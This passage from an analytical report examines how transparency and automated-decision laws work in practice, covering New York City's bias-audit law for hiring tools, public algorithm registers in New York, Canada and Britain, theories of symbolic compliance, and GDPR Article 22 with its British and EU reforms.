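The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must name the qualifications or characteristics that the tool assesses. It must also explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one.

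Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts a year could cost an employer up to $547,500. But the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports.

### Working out an impact ratio

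The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 42 of 150 women for an interview. The selection rates are 40 per cent and 28 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70.

American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80 may indicate discrimination. The tool in the example would have reached 0.80 if it had selected 48 women instead of 42.

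Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the 0.70 ratio but, according to the department's answers for employers, "does not require any specific actions" after an audit, so the employer can keep using the tool unchanged. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply. Under those laws, a ratio below 0.80 is a reason to investigate but does not prove a violation, because the employer may be able to show that its criteria are relevant to the job.

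If a tool scores people but does not select them, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss a large gap among the people who get interviews. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The employer can publish a ratio of 48 ÷ 52, or 0.92, and comply with the law. If it interviews only the top 20 and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

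The ratio for a small group can also change substantially because of one person. In one of the department's worked examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33, because only three of the 12 scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. One more high-scoring Asian woman would have raised the ratio to about 0.44. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. *Null Compliance* found that auditors used this exemption to omit 20 per cent of the ratios in the audits it collected. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups, who are among the people most exposed to discrimination.

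### What 155 students found

In October and November 2023, the same researchers had 155 Cornell students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes. The researchers then checked the findings and contacted the employers, and found two more audits.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
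|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than one employer in 20 had published an audit. The true share among all employers in the city was probably lower, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers whose audits they already knew about. However, the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

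The researchers give seven possible reasons why the students found nothing for the other 373 employers, and do not accuse them of breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may still be waiting for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and kept the results private. It may send its notices by email or post, or may have put the documents where the students did not look. Some of these reasons are lawful and others are not, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. The researchers call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that comply but not the violations, because they do not know how many employers the law covers.

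Employers' replies suggest that the law's scope is a large part of the explanation. Of the 26 that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The group was small and self-selected, but lawyers and auditors gave a similar account to the Cybersecurity Law Report in September 2023. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* quotes the auditor Paul White, who had several clients that put their audits aside after the department published its final rule. They argued that people were involved enough in their decisions for the law not to apply, which may have been true or may have been an attempt to avoid the law.

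Another lawyer, K.C. Halm, raised a weakness in this argument in the same article. Suppose 600 people apply, software ranks them, and recruiters carefully read the top 30 applications to decide whom to interview. The software's ranking alone eliminated the other 570 applicants, so on Halm's reading the employer would arguably need an audit. The department could test this by asking an employer how many low-ranked applications anyone had opened.

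Even where employers had published the documents, job seekers would have struggled to use them. Some employers put them in a footer, others in a list of frequently asked questions or a downloadable file. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Only 31 per cent of the documents that the students took for audits were audits. The researchers judged that none of the audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who avoided the software would also not know whether the human recruiters were any fairer.

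### What the published audits contain

Fleischer-Black compared the first five audits that the Cybersecurity Law Report could find.

| Employer | Applications | Lowest impact ratio | Ethnic categories left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBCUniversal | 4.1 million, from several employers | at least 0.82 | none |
| Morgan Stanley | 263,064 | 0.90 | none |
| Bloomberg | 7,930 | at least 0.83 | 5 |
| The Hartford | 140 and 136, for two jobs | 0.33 | 5 |
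| Frito-Lay | not reported | 0.62 | 13 |

The three employers with many applications all stayed above 0.80, while the two that fell below it had small groups. The Hartford's auditor warned that its ratios "may be volatile or meaningless". Large totals can also hide problems. NBCUniversal's audit combined results from several employers that used the same tool, so the average could conceal one where the tool treated a group badly. NBCUniversal and Morgan Stanley had tools that gave scores, and their auditors noted that they would have assessed something other than what the law prescribes.

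*Null Compliance* covers more audits. The 18 employers had published 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.80. The researchers doubt that hiring software in New York puts groups at a large disadvantage as rarely as these ratios suggest. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms also had clients that paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit.

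An employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private, because the audit calculates the same figure that a rejected applicant would use in a discrimination claim, and the law does not protect employers that publish it. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client that a city fine is the smaller risk. One employer removed its audit from its website before the students began their search, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups. The employer did not reply to the researchers, and it may have been hiding the result or may have stopped using the tool in New York.

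The published ratios are therefore poor evidence of how fair hiring tools are in general. They also cannot show whether the tools have improved, because the average could rise without any improvement if more employers with bad results stopped publishing them.

### How the city enforced the law

That June, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told city council members that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described an "education-first approach" and said the department had not received a significant number of complaints.

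Six months later, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

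Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. They work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for their business. They also report that the department took the 32 names from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. All 32 had therefore made at least some effort to comply, and the review did not cover the much larger number of employers that had published nothing.

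The low number of complaints is also weak evidence that employers complied. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department also asks people to give the name and type of the tool in their complaint, but employers do not have to name the tool, even in a published audit. Applicants who received no notice may not know that a tool was used at all, which makes the most serious violations the hardest to report.

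*Null Compliance* describes a law that relies on complaints and gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows such investigations and that the department rarely carried them out. In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all 17 potential violations.

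The department has since become more assertive. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in early 2026, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Levine has also promised to enforce existing laws as part of the city's AI strategy, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. It is unclear whether this will extend to Local Law 144, the hiring law, since his best-known initiatives concern prices and subscriptions, and no fine under that law appears to have become public. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms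 affect employees.

### Public registers in New York, Canada and Britain

Governments have also promised to publish information about their own algorithms. In practice, they have also relied on agencies to volunteer it, although publication should be easier to enforce here because the agencies answer to the same government that wants the information.

New York City publishes a yearly report on its agencies' algorithmic tools. City & State (2026) reports that the State Comptroller criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools and for making some risk assessments voluntary. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out recommendations the Comptroller made in 2023. City agencies must also audit their hiring software under Local Law 144. The City of New York (2025) acknowledged in a document on racial equity that agencies do these audits themselves, without a standard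 process or a central place to publish the results.

Canada's approach is more ambitious because the result of an assessment affects how a department may use the system. Under the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before it starts using a system to make or support administrative decisions, and must publish the result. The duty covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and likely effects, and its score places the system in one of four levels. A person must make the final decision if the system is in either of the two higher levels; otherwise, the software may decide alone.

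Safeguards can lower a system's risk score. Suppose a system scores 55 per cent of the maximum for risk, which puts it in level III (51 to 75 per cent). If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for safeguards, such as consulting experts and testing the data for bias, it can deduct 15 per cent from the risk score. The system then falls to level II and no longer needs a human decision-maker. This gives departments a good reason to add safeguards, but the department that fills in the questionnaire also benefits from the lower level.

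Canadian government departments have published few assessments. In spring 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed about 300 government uses of AI and automation, when departments had published only about 20 assessments. The gap is not a count of violations, because many of those tools made no decisions about individuals and others predated the rule. As in New York, outsiders did not know how many systems the duty covered. In November 2025 the government published its own register of more than 400 AI systems, which makes it easier to ask why a particular system has no assessment.

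Britain has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in which public bodies describe a tool, its data, its part in decisions and how people supervise it. The government introduced it in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024, by policy, not statute. In November 2024, the *Guardian* reported that no department had registered a tool since the duty was announced. The government released a batch of records the following month, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025, a number that has since grown.

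It is hard to say how many records there should have been. In a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, 32 of 87 public bodies said they already used AI, typically for one or two purposes, but the standard also covers simpler algorithms and exempts some sensitive uses. The number of records also does not show whether a department changed a tool while filling in the form.

### Did publication change any tool?

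The clearest documented change comes from the survey in *Null Compliance*. One employer replied that it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but has chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, in order to comply with the law. It left the tools themselves unchanged. Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer whom Fleischer-Black interviewed, had seen other employers discuss doing the same but did not know whether they did. At the employer that replied, people now make decisions about city applicants that software would otherwise have influenced. Those decisions may not be fairer, because no law requires an audit of the recruiters.

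There is no comparably clear case of an employer or vendor that corrected a tool because of a published ratio. Such corrections may well have happened out of public view, since a vendor that sees a ratio of 0.70 in a draft audit could adjust the software and publish only the better figure. *Null Compliance* describes this kind of private effect as the law's most promising one. Employers have to measure what their tools do, discuss the results and ask whether they need the tools at all. This effect is plausible, but only employers' internal records could confirm it.

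Defenders of publication also argue that journalists, campaigners and courts can act on what they find, even if job seekers cannot. New York offers some support for this. Without the published audits and the lists that researchers and campaigners made of them, the department could not have reviewed the 32 companies, and the Comptroller could not have shown how much the department had missed. In Britain, departments published a batch of records within weeks of critical press coverage. In both cases, outside scrutiny put pressure on the authorities responsible for transparency but led to no documented change in any tool.

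Campaigners have forced a government to withdraw a tool even without a register. In August 2020 Britain's Home Office stopped using software that sorted visa applications partly by nationality, after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants took the department to court. Britain introduced its transparency standard 15 months later. A register might have revealed the software sooner, but the campaigners also needed the money to sue and a law that the software arguably broke.

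In *New Research*, Consumer Reports' summary of the study, the same researchers recommend that such laws cover every tool that ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. They also recommend that employers upload their audits to a central database in a consistent format, so that outsiders could compare a tool's results across employers and over time. Regulators could check for violations, because an employer that used ranking software and had no entry in the database would be breaking the law.

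## When did compliance stay on paper, and why?

An employer in New York that publishes a bias audit and keeps using the same hiring tool has complied with Local Law 144. Its compliance was only formal if the system, the human review and the decisions would all have been the same without the audit. We can apply the same test to each step an organisation took to comply with a rule.

Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 applicants a month, and the bank adopts a policy requiring an employee to check every refusal. If the employee confirms all 1,000 in one afternoon, at 15 seconds each, the bank refuses the same people it would have refused without the policy. If the employee instead reads the files, calls some applicants and reverses 30 refusals, the policy has changed both how the bank reviews refusals and whom it refuses.

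A step can fail this test even when everyone acted in good faith. A hiring tool that already treated groups equally needs no correction after an audit. A clear letter giving a bank's reasons also leaves the bank's system unchanged, but a duty to inform people requires nothing more. A more useful test for letters is whether the bank could have sent the same text to a different applicant.

### Other responses that look similar

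| Response | What a bank might do | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal compliance | Appoint a reviewer who confirms every refusal | Results stay the same when the reviewer is absent |
| Open violation | Automate refusals with no legal basis and no safeguards | The bank has taken no steps to comply |
| Scope avoidance | Call the score "advice" so that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply | Staff treat the score as a cut-off |
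| Honest uncertainty | Get conflicting legal advice and choose a defensible reading | The bank changes its practice once a court settles the question |

These categories overlap. Using a token reviewer is formal compliance, but it is also a violation if the bank has no valid exception, because the decision is still solely automated. Scope avoidance can bring a real improvement if the bank avoids Article 22 by giving its reviewers the power and time to change results.

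At first, many organizations were genuinely unsure what the rules required. An early trade article, *GDPR uncertainty could spell trouble for machine learning*, quotes an expert who thought the line between compliance and non-compliance was "simply not yet clear" for automated decisions. Uncertainty becomes a weaker excuse as courts answer the open questions. Since the SCHUFA judgment, for example, lenders have had less room for honest doubt when they claim that a credit score was not decisive.

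### How symbols come to count as compliance

The best-known theory of formal compliance comes from Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law who studied discrimination at work. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) summarises her account, which begins with a vague law. The US Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by employers but does not define it, so personnel managers and company lawyers had to decide what the law required. They treated the law mainly as a lawsuit risk. Companies wrote anti-discrimination policies, appointed diversity officers and set up complaint procedures, and other companies copied them. Employees then took their complaints to a company officer instead of a court, so the company was interpreting the law in its own case.

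Some of these arrangements were empty, such as a policy that a company never enforced or a diversity officer without any power. But judges gradually began to rely on them, at first only mentioning a company's procedures in their opinions and later treating them as evidence. Eventually some judges accepted the mere existence of procedures as sufficient proof that the company had not discriminated. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that the law is supposed to regulate end up shaping what it means.

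In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and her colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges deferred to companies' procedures more often over time, especially when the person suing had little power. This is good evidence about judges, but it does not show how many of the procedures were empty.

Waldman argues that the same thing is happening to privacy law. The evidence comes from interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives of compliance-software firms, and from product demonstrations and industry webinars. The GDPR uses broad terms such as privacy "by design", which firms must interpret for themselves. It also requires records and risk assessments, which a firm can produce without changing a product. Waldman found that many privacy professionals sincerely want to protect customers but often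 define their task as reducing the company's legal risk, which a paper trail does well. Waldman considers the process incomplete and reversible. Interviews cannot establish how common it is across the industry.

*Let's Talk* (2019), a review essay on Edelman's book, names three conditions that favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and professionals who interpret the law for firms. Article 22 meets all three, since it sets no clear or measurable standard for human review and firms depend on lawyers and vendors to tell them how much review is enough. The American duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit is less ambiguous.

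European courts have varied in how much they defer to firms' procedures. The Austrian court that approved the employment service's algorithm relied largely on the design of the review, but the Amsterdam appeal court wanted proof of what Uber's reviewers had contributed.

### The case for open-ended duties

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, law and information scholars at Berkeley, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about vague law. For *Privacy in Europe* (2013), they interviewed and surveyed corporate privacy officers, regulators and others in Germany, France and Spain, and compared the results with their earlier American research.

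Leading firms in Germany and the United States had the strongest privacy departments. Their senior privacy officers took part in strategy, and staff in the business units raised privacy questions during product design. Spanish firms mostly left privacy to a central legal team. French firms varied more but, like Spanish firms, concentrated on formal reporting requirements.

Bamberger and Mulligan attribute part of the difference to the form of the rules. American firms faced a broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, and German regulators mostly advised firms and could not issue binding regulations, so firms in both countries needed their own experts to work out what the law required. In France, the regulator gave detailed instructions for registering databases, and a firm could comply by filling in the forms correctly. Privacy campaigners, the press and the risk of public embarrassment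 also mattered.

Both sides call the move of legal questions into company management "managerialization." Edelman and Waldman fear that managers will replace the law's aims with their own. Bamberger and Mulligan hope that managers will consider privacy while making important choices, instead of leaving it for lawyers to review afterward. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), another essay on Edelman's book, takes a middle position, arguing that managerialization does not always harm equality at work.

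The evidence for the optimistic account may be too favourable. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American privacy officers whom their peers had identified as industry leaders. These officers were well placed to describe good practice, but they were describing their own work, and their firms were probably better than average. The research also measured how firms organised privacy, not what happened to customers. Waldman's earlier interviews with engineers suggest that the two can differ. At least some engineers had a narrower idea of privacy than their company's privacy office did, and often made decisions case by case with speed and efficiency in mind.

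A bank could therefore have a respected privacy officer and a lending model that the officer has never influenced. To decide which of the two accounts fits a firm, we would need to know whether its privacy staff have ever delayed, changed or stopped a system. The four-country comparison does not settle this, and it predates the GDPR, which now applies the same text in Germany, France and Spain.

### What organisations did about automated decisions

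Two British studies come closer to the rules on automated decisions. Addis and Kutar, in *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Artificial Intelligence (AI) and UK Organisations*, interviewed nine experts between March and October 2019, when the GDPR still applied in Britain. They were privacy lawyers, data protection consultants, technology businesspeople and machine-learning specialists, and most had advised many organisations. The experts agreed that many organisations did not yet comply.

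The interviewees generally assumed that a decision was less risky if a person took part in it. None of them mentioned the problems that can arise when people work with software, such as relying too much on its output. If their clients assumed the same, many probably put a person in the process and considered that enough.

One interviewee described a more useful arrangement, in which companies usually automated a decision fully when the result favoured the customer and sent it to a person when it did not. This could be a safeguard, because customers most need one when they are refused. But the interviewee explained the arrangement in terms of business risk, and did not say that Article 22 was the reason or how often the reviewer changed the result.

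Some public bodies carried out risk assessments even for low-risk projects that did not need them, which Addis and Kutar see as a sign of a tick-box culture. Many private firms did none and regarded them as a "luxury". One interviewee had seen managers sign off documents about AI systems without understanding the consequences.

Nine interviews are too few to estimate a percentage, and the experts were describing other people's organisations. For the second, broader study, Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *Recruitment rewired* (2026), concludes that many employers that automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards. Most had told the ICO that they used their tools only to support decisions,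 according to *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

The employers volunteered and the regulator did not audit them, so the finding is an informed judgement, not a count of violations. Volunteers are probably more confident than other employers that they comply, which makes the result more worrying. Their willingness to take part also suggests that much of the problem is misunderstanding, because an employer that knew it was breaking the law would have had little reason to describe its hiring process to the regulator.

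### Four ways compliance stays on paper

**Firms decide for themselves whether Article 22 applies to them.** The employers in the British study had decided that they were only using decision support. If a firm is wrong about this, the mistake is harder to discover, because the firm will not tell applicants about an automated decision or how to contest it. Firms can often make this argument because, as *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out, much automation supplements human judgement and so appears to escape the prohibition.

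**The firm adds a nominal reviewer.** One consultant in the early trade article suggested that banks put an "airgap" of human intervention into their models. Uber's reviewers in Kraków may have been an example of this. Even a conscientious reviewer may have little to add. If a bank adopts a model because it predicts better than its loan officers, the officers have good reason to accept its results. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) warns that meaningful human input is very difficult in that situation.

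Recent changes to British law may encourage firms to use token human reviewers. Since February 2026, firms may make most significant decisions automatically, provided they inform people and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports criticism that the new rules reward token involvement. A firm that can pass off a nominal reviewer as meaningfully involved avoids the safeguards and the duty to explain the decision's logic on request.

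**The firm supplies template text.** Many organisations in Wulf and Seizov's German test answered with their privacy policy, which tells recipients nothing about their own case. Templates cost little, and a lawyer has to approve them only once. They do no harm when used for information that is the same for everyone, such as how to complain.

**Outsiders cannot see the system.** For *Humanless Resources*, a July 2026 investigation, Privacy International tested two AI recruitment platforms and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. The platforms explained little about how they had calculated the scores. The test showed that the scores were unreliable, but such a test cannot show whether an employer's recruiters notice and correct them.

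*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) goes further and argues that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a person really made a decision. This is true for a rejected applicant, but a court can require the firm to prove it. A log showing which records the reviewer opened, how long each review took and how often the result changed would be hard to fake for thousands of cases.

### When does a redesign pay?

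Even a firm that understands the rules may find formal compliance cheaper. Suppose a lender believes that its automated refusals carry a 1 per cent chance each year of a €5 million fine, an expected cost of €50,000 a year. Redesigning the system and its review process would cost €300,000. If the lender plans to replace the system in three years, the redesign would avoid only €150,000 in expected fines. The system would have to stay in use for more than six years before the expected fines avoided exceeded the cost of the redesign.

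The lender's third option is to spend €20,000 on writing a policy and appointing a nominal reviewer, which its lawyers think will halve the chance of a fine. The table shows the expected cost of each option over three years. All figures are invented.

| Situation | Do nothing | Comply on paper | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million fine | €150,000 | €95,000 | €300,000 |
| The same fine, plus €10 million in lost business | €450,000 | €245,000 | €300,000 |
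| The same losses, but paperwork gives no protection | €450,000 | €470,000 | €300,000 |

In the second row, bad publicity makes a redesign cheaper than doing nothing, but paperwork is still the cheapest option. The redesign would cost less than the paperwork only if the fine and the lost business together exceeded about €18.7 million. In the third row, the regulator examines what reviewers actually do, and the redesign becomes the cheapest option without any increase in the fine. Higher penalties can therefore produce more paperwork if regulators accept paperwork as proof of compliance.

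Contracts can matter more than fines because a lender is much more likely to lose a contract than to be fined. If a business partner worth €150,000 a year in profit will not sign without seeing evidence of real review, the lender would lose €450,000 over three years. That justifies the redesign even if no regulator investigates. But if the partner accepts a certificate without checking it, the lender has another reason to buy the certificate.

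Licensing has a similar effect when a firm needs approval before it can use a system. If each month of delay costs the lender €100,000, a redesign that avoids more than three months of delay pays for itself. Addis and Kutar's interviewees reported better compliance in regulated sectors such as finance, but also in the public sector, where organisations had been doing risk assessments long before the GDPR, so licensing is only part of the explanation.

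Nobody knows the real yearly chance of a fine, and it varies by country and sector. Under the EU's older rule on automated decisions, a "dead letter" in practice, the chance was close to zero. In Britain, critics accuse the regulator of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). The chance may soon rise for EU employers, because the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment for its coordinated enforcement action in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a software vendor's blog post.

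The calculation also depends on the firm's size, because the GDPR's maximum fines rise with turnover. For a company that could face a fine as large as Uber's €824,990,000, a 1 per cent annual chance of that fine is an expected cost of about €8.2 million a year, enough to pay for 27 of the lender's redesigns.

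## Did the rules hold back the use of machine learning?

Critics of Article 22 argue that it stops organisations from automating decisions that software could make faster and more cheaply. Many firms adopted machine learning while the article applied to them, but nobody knows how many more would have done so without it. Economists have found that the GDPR as a whole made firms use less data and, at least at first, reduced investment in young European technology companies. Their studies do not isolate the effect of Article 22. Britain replaced the article in February 2026 while the EU kept it, so researchers now have a better chance to measure its effect.

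### How the rule could deter automation

In 2021, a British government taskforce chaired by the politician Iain Duncan Smith proposed abolishing Article 22. It argued that firms had to maintain a separate manual process for people who objected to automation, which made automating routine work costly and impractical.

That cost depends on whether the firm can rely on one of the article's three exceptions (contract, law or consent). Suppose a lender refuses 30,000 applications a year and a careful review costs €20. With an exception, it has to review only the refusals that people contest. If applicants contest 1 per cent of them, the reviews cost €6,000 a year. Without an exception, a person has to take a meaningful part in every refusal, which costs €600,000. The safeguards are therefore fairly cheap, but the need for an exception could deter a firm. A firm that can't tell whether it has one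 may pay for reviewers it doesn't need, or drop the project.

Article 22 did not stop every firm from automating. Uber's software blocked drivers for years while it was in force, and Britain's data protection authority believes that many employers automate recruitment without the required safeguards. Such cases are the usual reply to the claim that the rules held back machine learning, but regulators and courts only see firms that went ahead. If a bank shelved a lending model in 2019 because its lawyers were nervous, no complaint or judgment would record it.

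### What adoption surveys show

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms about AI in 2024, when Article 22 still applied in Britain. Three-quarters of the firms used AI, up from 58 per cent in the 2022 survey. The firms reported that 55 per cent of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent involved fully autonomous decisions.

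The critics' argument would explain the 2 per cent figure, but so would caution unrelated to the rule, since firms rated most of their AI uses as having little importance for the business. The figure is also harder to interpret because the survey counted uses, not decisions. Suppose a bank has 50 AI systems, one of which decides all 200,000 of its credit card applications while the other 49 summarise documents or flag payments for staff. Only 2 per cent of the bank's uses are fully autonomous, but no person decides any card application.

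The firms named data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI. This is the survey's most direct evidence for the critics. However, data protection law also covers security, consent, retention and transfers abroad, and a firm may find a rule burdensome and still use AI.

The survey also casts doubt on whether duties to explain kept opaque systems out of use. In it, 46 per cent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34 per cent said they understood it completely. The regulators attributed the lack of full understanding largely to models bought from outside suppliers. Some of those models probably make no decisions about customers, so the answers don't show that firms were unable to explain why they had refused a loan.

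EU-wide data are broader and less informative about decisions. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 20 per cent of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. Article 22 did not change in that time, so it was compatible with rapid growth, though growth might have been faster without it.

Differences between countries are more useful evidence. In 2025, 42 per cent of Danish enterprises used AI, compared with about 5 per cent in Romania, although the same Article 22 applies in both. Income, skills and the mix of industries must therefore matter a great deal, unless Romanian authorities enforce the article far more strictly than Danish ones, and there is no evidence that they do. Eurostat also asks firms that considered AI but decided against it for their reasons. The most common has been a lack of expertise, but firms also often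 cite legal uncertainty and privacy concerns. However, Eurostat's definition of AI includes tools that transcribe speech or generate text, which firms can use without making automated decisions about anyone.

### What economists have measured

The best economic studies compare European firms with similar firms elsewhere, before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after the law took effect, EU firms' data storage had fallen by 26 per cent and their computation by 15 per cent, relative to comparable American firms. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20 per cent rise in the cost of data.

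This is strong evidence that the GDPR changed what firms did, because it comes from actual use rather than a survey. But it is little evidence about the effect of Article 22, which restricts decisions and doesn't limit how much data a firm may keep. The GDPR's duties to collect no more data than necessary and to delete old data are a much more likely explanation for the fall in storage. The legislature may also have wanted some of that fall. A firm loses nothing of value when it deletes ten-year-old customer records it never used, but a lender that deletes its record of past defaults may end up with a less accurate model.

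Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that the monthly number of venture capital deals in EU technology companies fell by about a quarter relative to the United States in the first year or so after the GDPR took effect. Investors may have feared the cost of compliance or waited to see how authorities would apply the law. The study measures short-run effects and doesn't show which of the GDPR's many duties worried investors.

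In a 2020 survey of AI companies by James Bessen and colleagues, start-ups with customers in Europe were more likely to have created a job for GDPR compliance or moved resources to it. A new compliance job is a considerable expense for a company with ten employees. Like the venture capital study, the survey measured the burden of the whole GDPR.

Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that, among online travel companies, the number of consumers a data intermediary could observe fell by about 12.5 per cent after the GDPR. The companies could follow the remaining consumers for longer, and those consumers became more valuable to advertisers, which offset part of the loss. The study concerns consent to tracking, so it is even less directly related to Article 22 than the cloud study.

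These studies are good evidence that the GDPR had an economic cost. They can't show that the restriction on automated decisions caused it, because the whole regulation took effect on the same day and the studies measured storage, investment or staffing rather than how firms make decisions about people.

### What Britain now allows

Britain kept the GDPR's text in its own law after leaving the EU. When the government consulted on deleting Article 22, most respondents objected, and it chose to rewrite the article instead. The Data (Use and Access) Act received royal assent in June 2025, and Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. As Rijo explains, the law now permits significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data.

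Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. In judging this, a firm must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. Article 22B keeps strict conditions for sensitive data, requiring either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contractual or legal ground. Article 22C requires firms to inform people and keeps the safeguards that the old article attached to decisions based on contract or consent. Article 22D lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful involvement and add to the safeguards.

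The main change is that firms no longer need one of the three exceptions when they use ordinary data. They still need a legal basis for processing, but this can be their own legitimate interests. Suppose an online marketplace's software closes a seller's account for suspected fraud. Under the old article, the marketplace had to argue that automation was necessary for the contract, or have an employee decide. It may now let the software decide, as long as it tells the seller and has someone reconsider the case on request.

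The effect should be smaller in lending, because many lenders could already rely on a contract or consent. It may be larger in recruitment, where an applicant who needs the job cannot easily refuse consent and a small employer would struggle to show that it needs software to choose. Some employers may find that the automation they already use has become lawful, but those that still offer none of the required safeguards are breaking the law.

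Supporters of the reform predicted that firms would automate routine decisions with more confidence and serve customers faster. Civil liberties groups, including Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group, warned that people would have to notice and challenge bad decisions that the old law would have prevented. Both predictions could come true. If a lender automates another 10,000 decisions and 2 per cent of them are wrong, 200 people have to complain to get the right decision, while the other 9,800 may get theirs sooner. Few people made such complaints under the old rules.

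### The EU's attempt to reword Article 22

The European Commission proposed a narrower change in its Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It would keep the three exceptions but make the contract exception easier to use. Under the regulators' guidelines, a firm's case for using that exception is weaker if an employee could make the decision instead. The Commission's wording would allow automation "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

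Suppose 60 people apply for a job and a recruiter could read all the applications in a day. An employer that followed the guidelines could not call automatic rejection necessary. Under the proposal, automatic rejection could count as necessary even though the recruiter could do the work. The employer would have to choose the less intrusive of two equally effective automated methods, for example software that reads CVs instead of software that also searches social media. It is unclear what else "necessary" would require, and courts would have to decide.

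The Commission's proposed wording would let firms automate significant decisions "only where" an exception applies, so it would still prohibit the rest, arguably more clearly than today's "right not to be subject" to such decisions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban, which is not quite accurate. The objection is much stronger if it concerns how many decisions the looser contract exception would cover.

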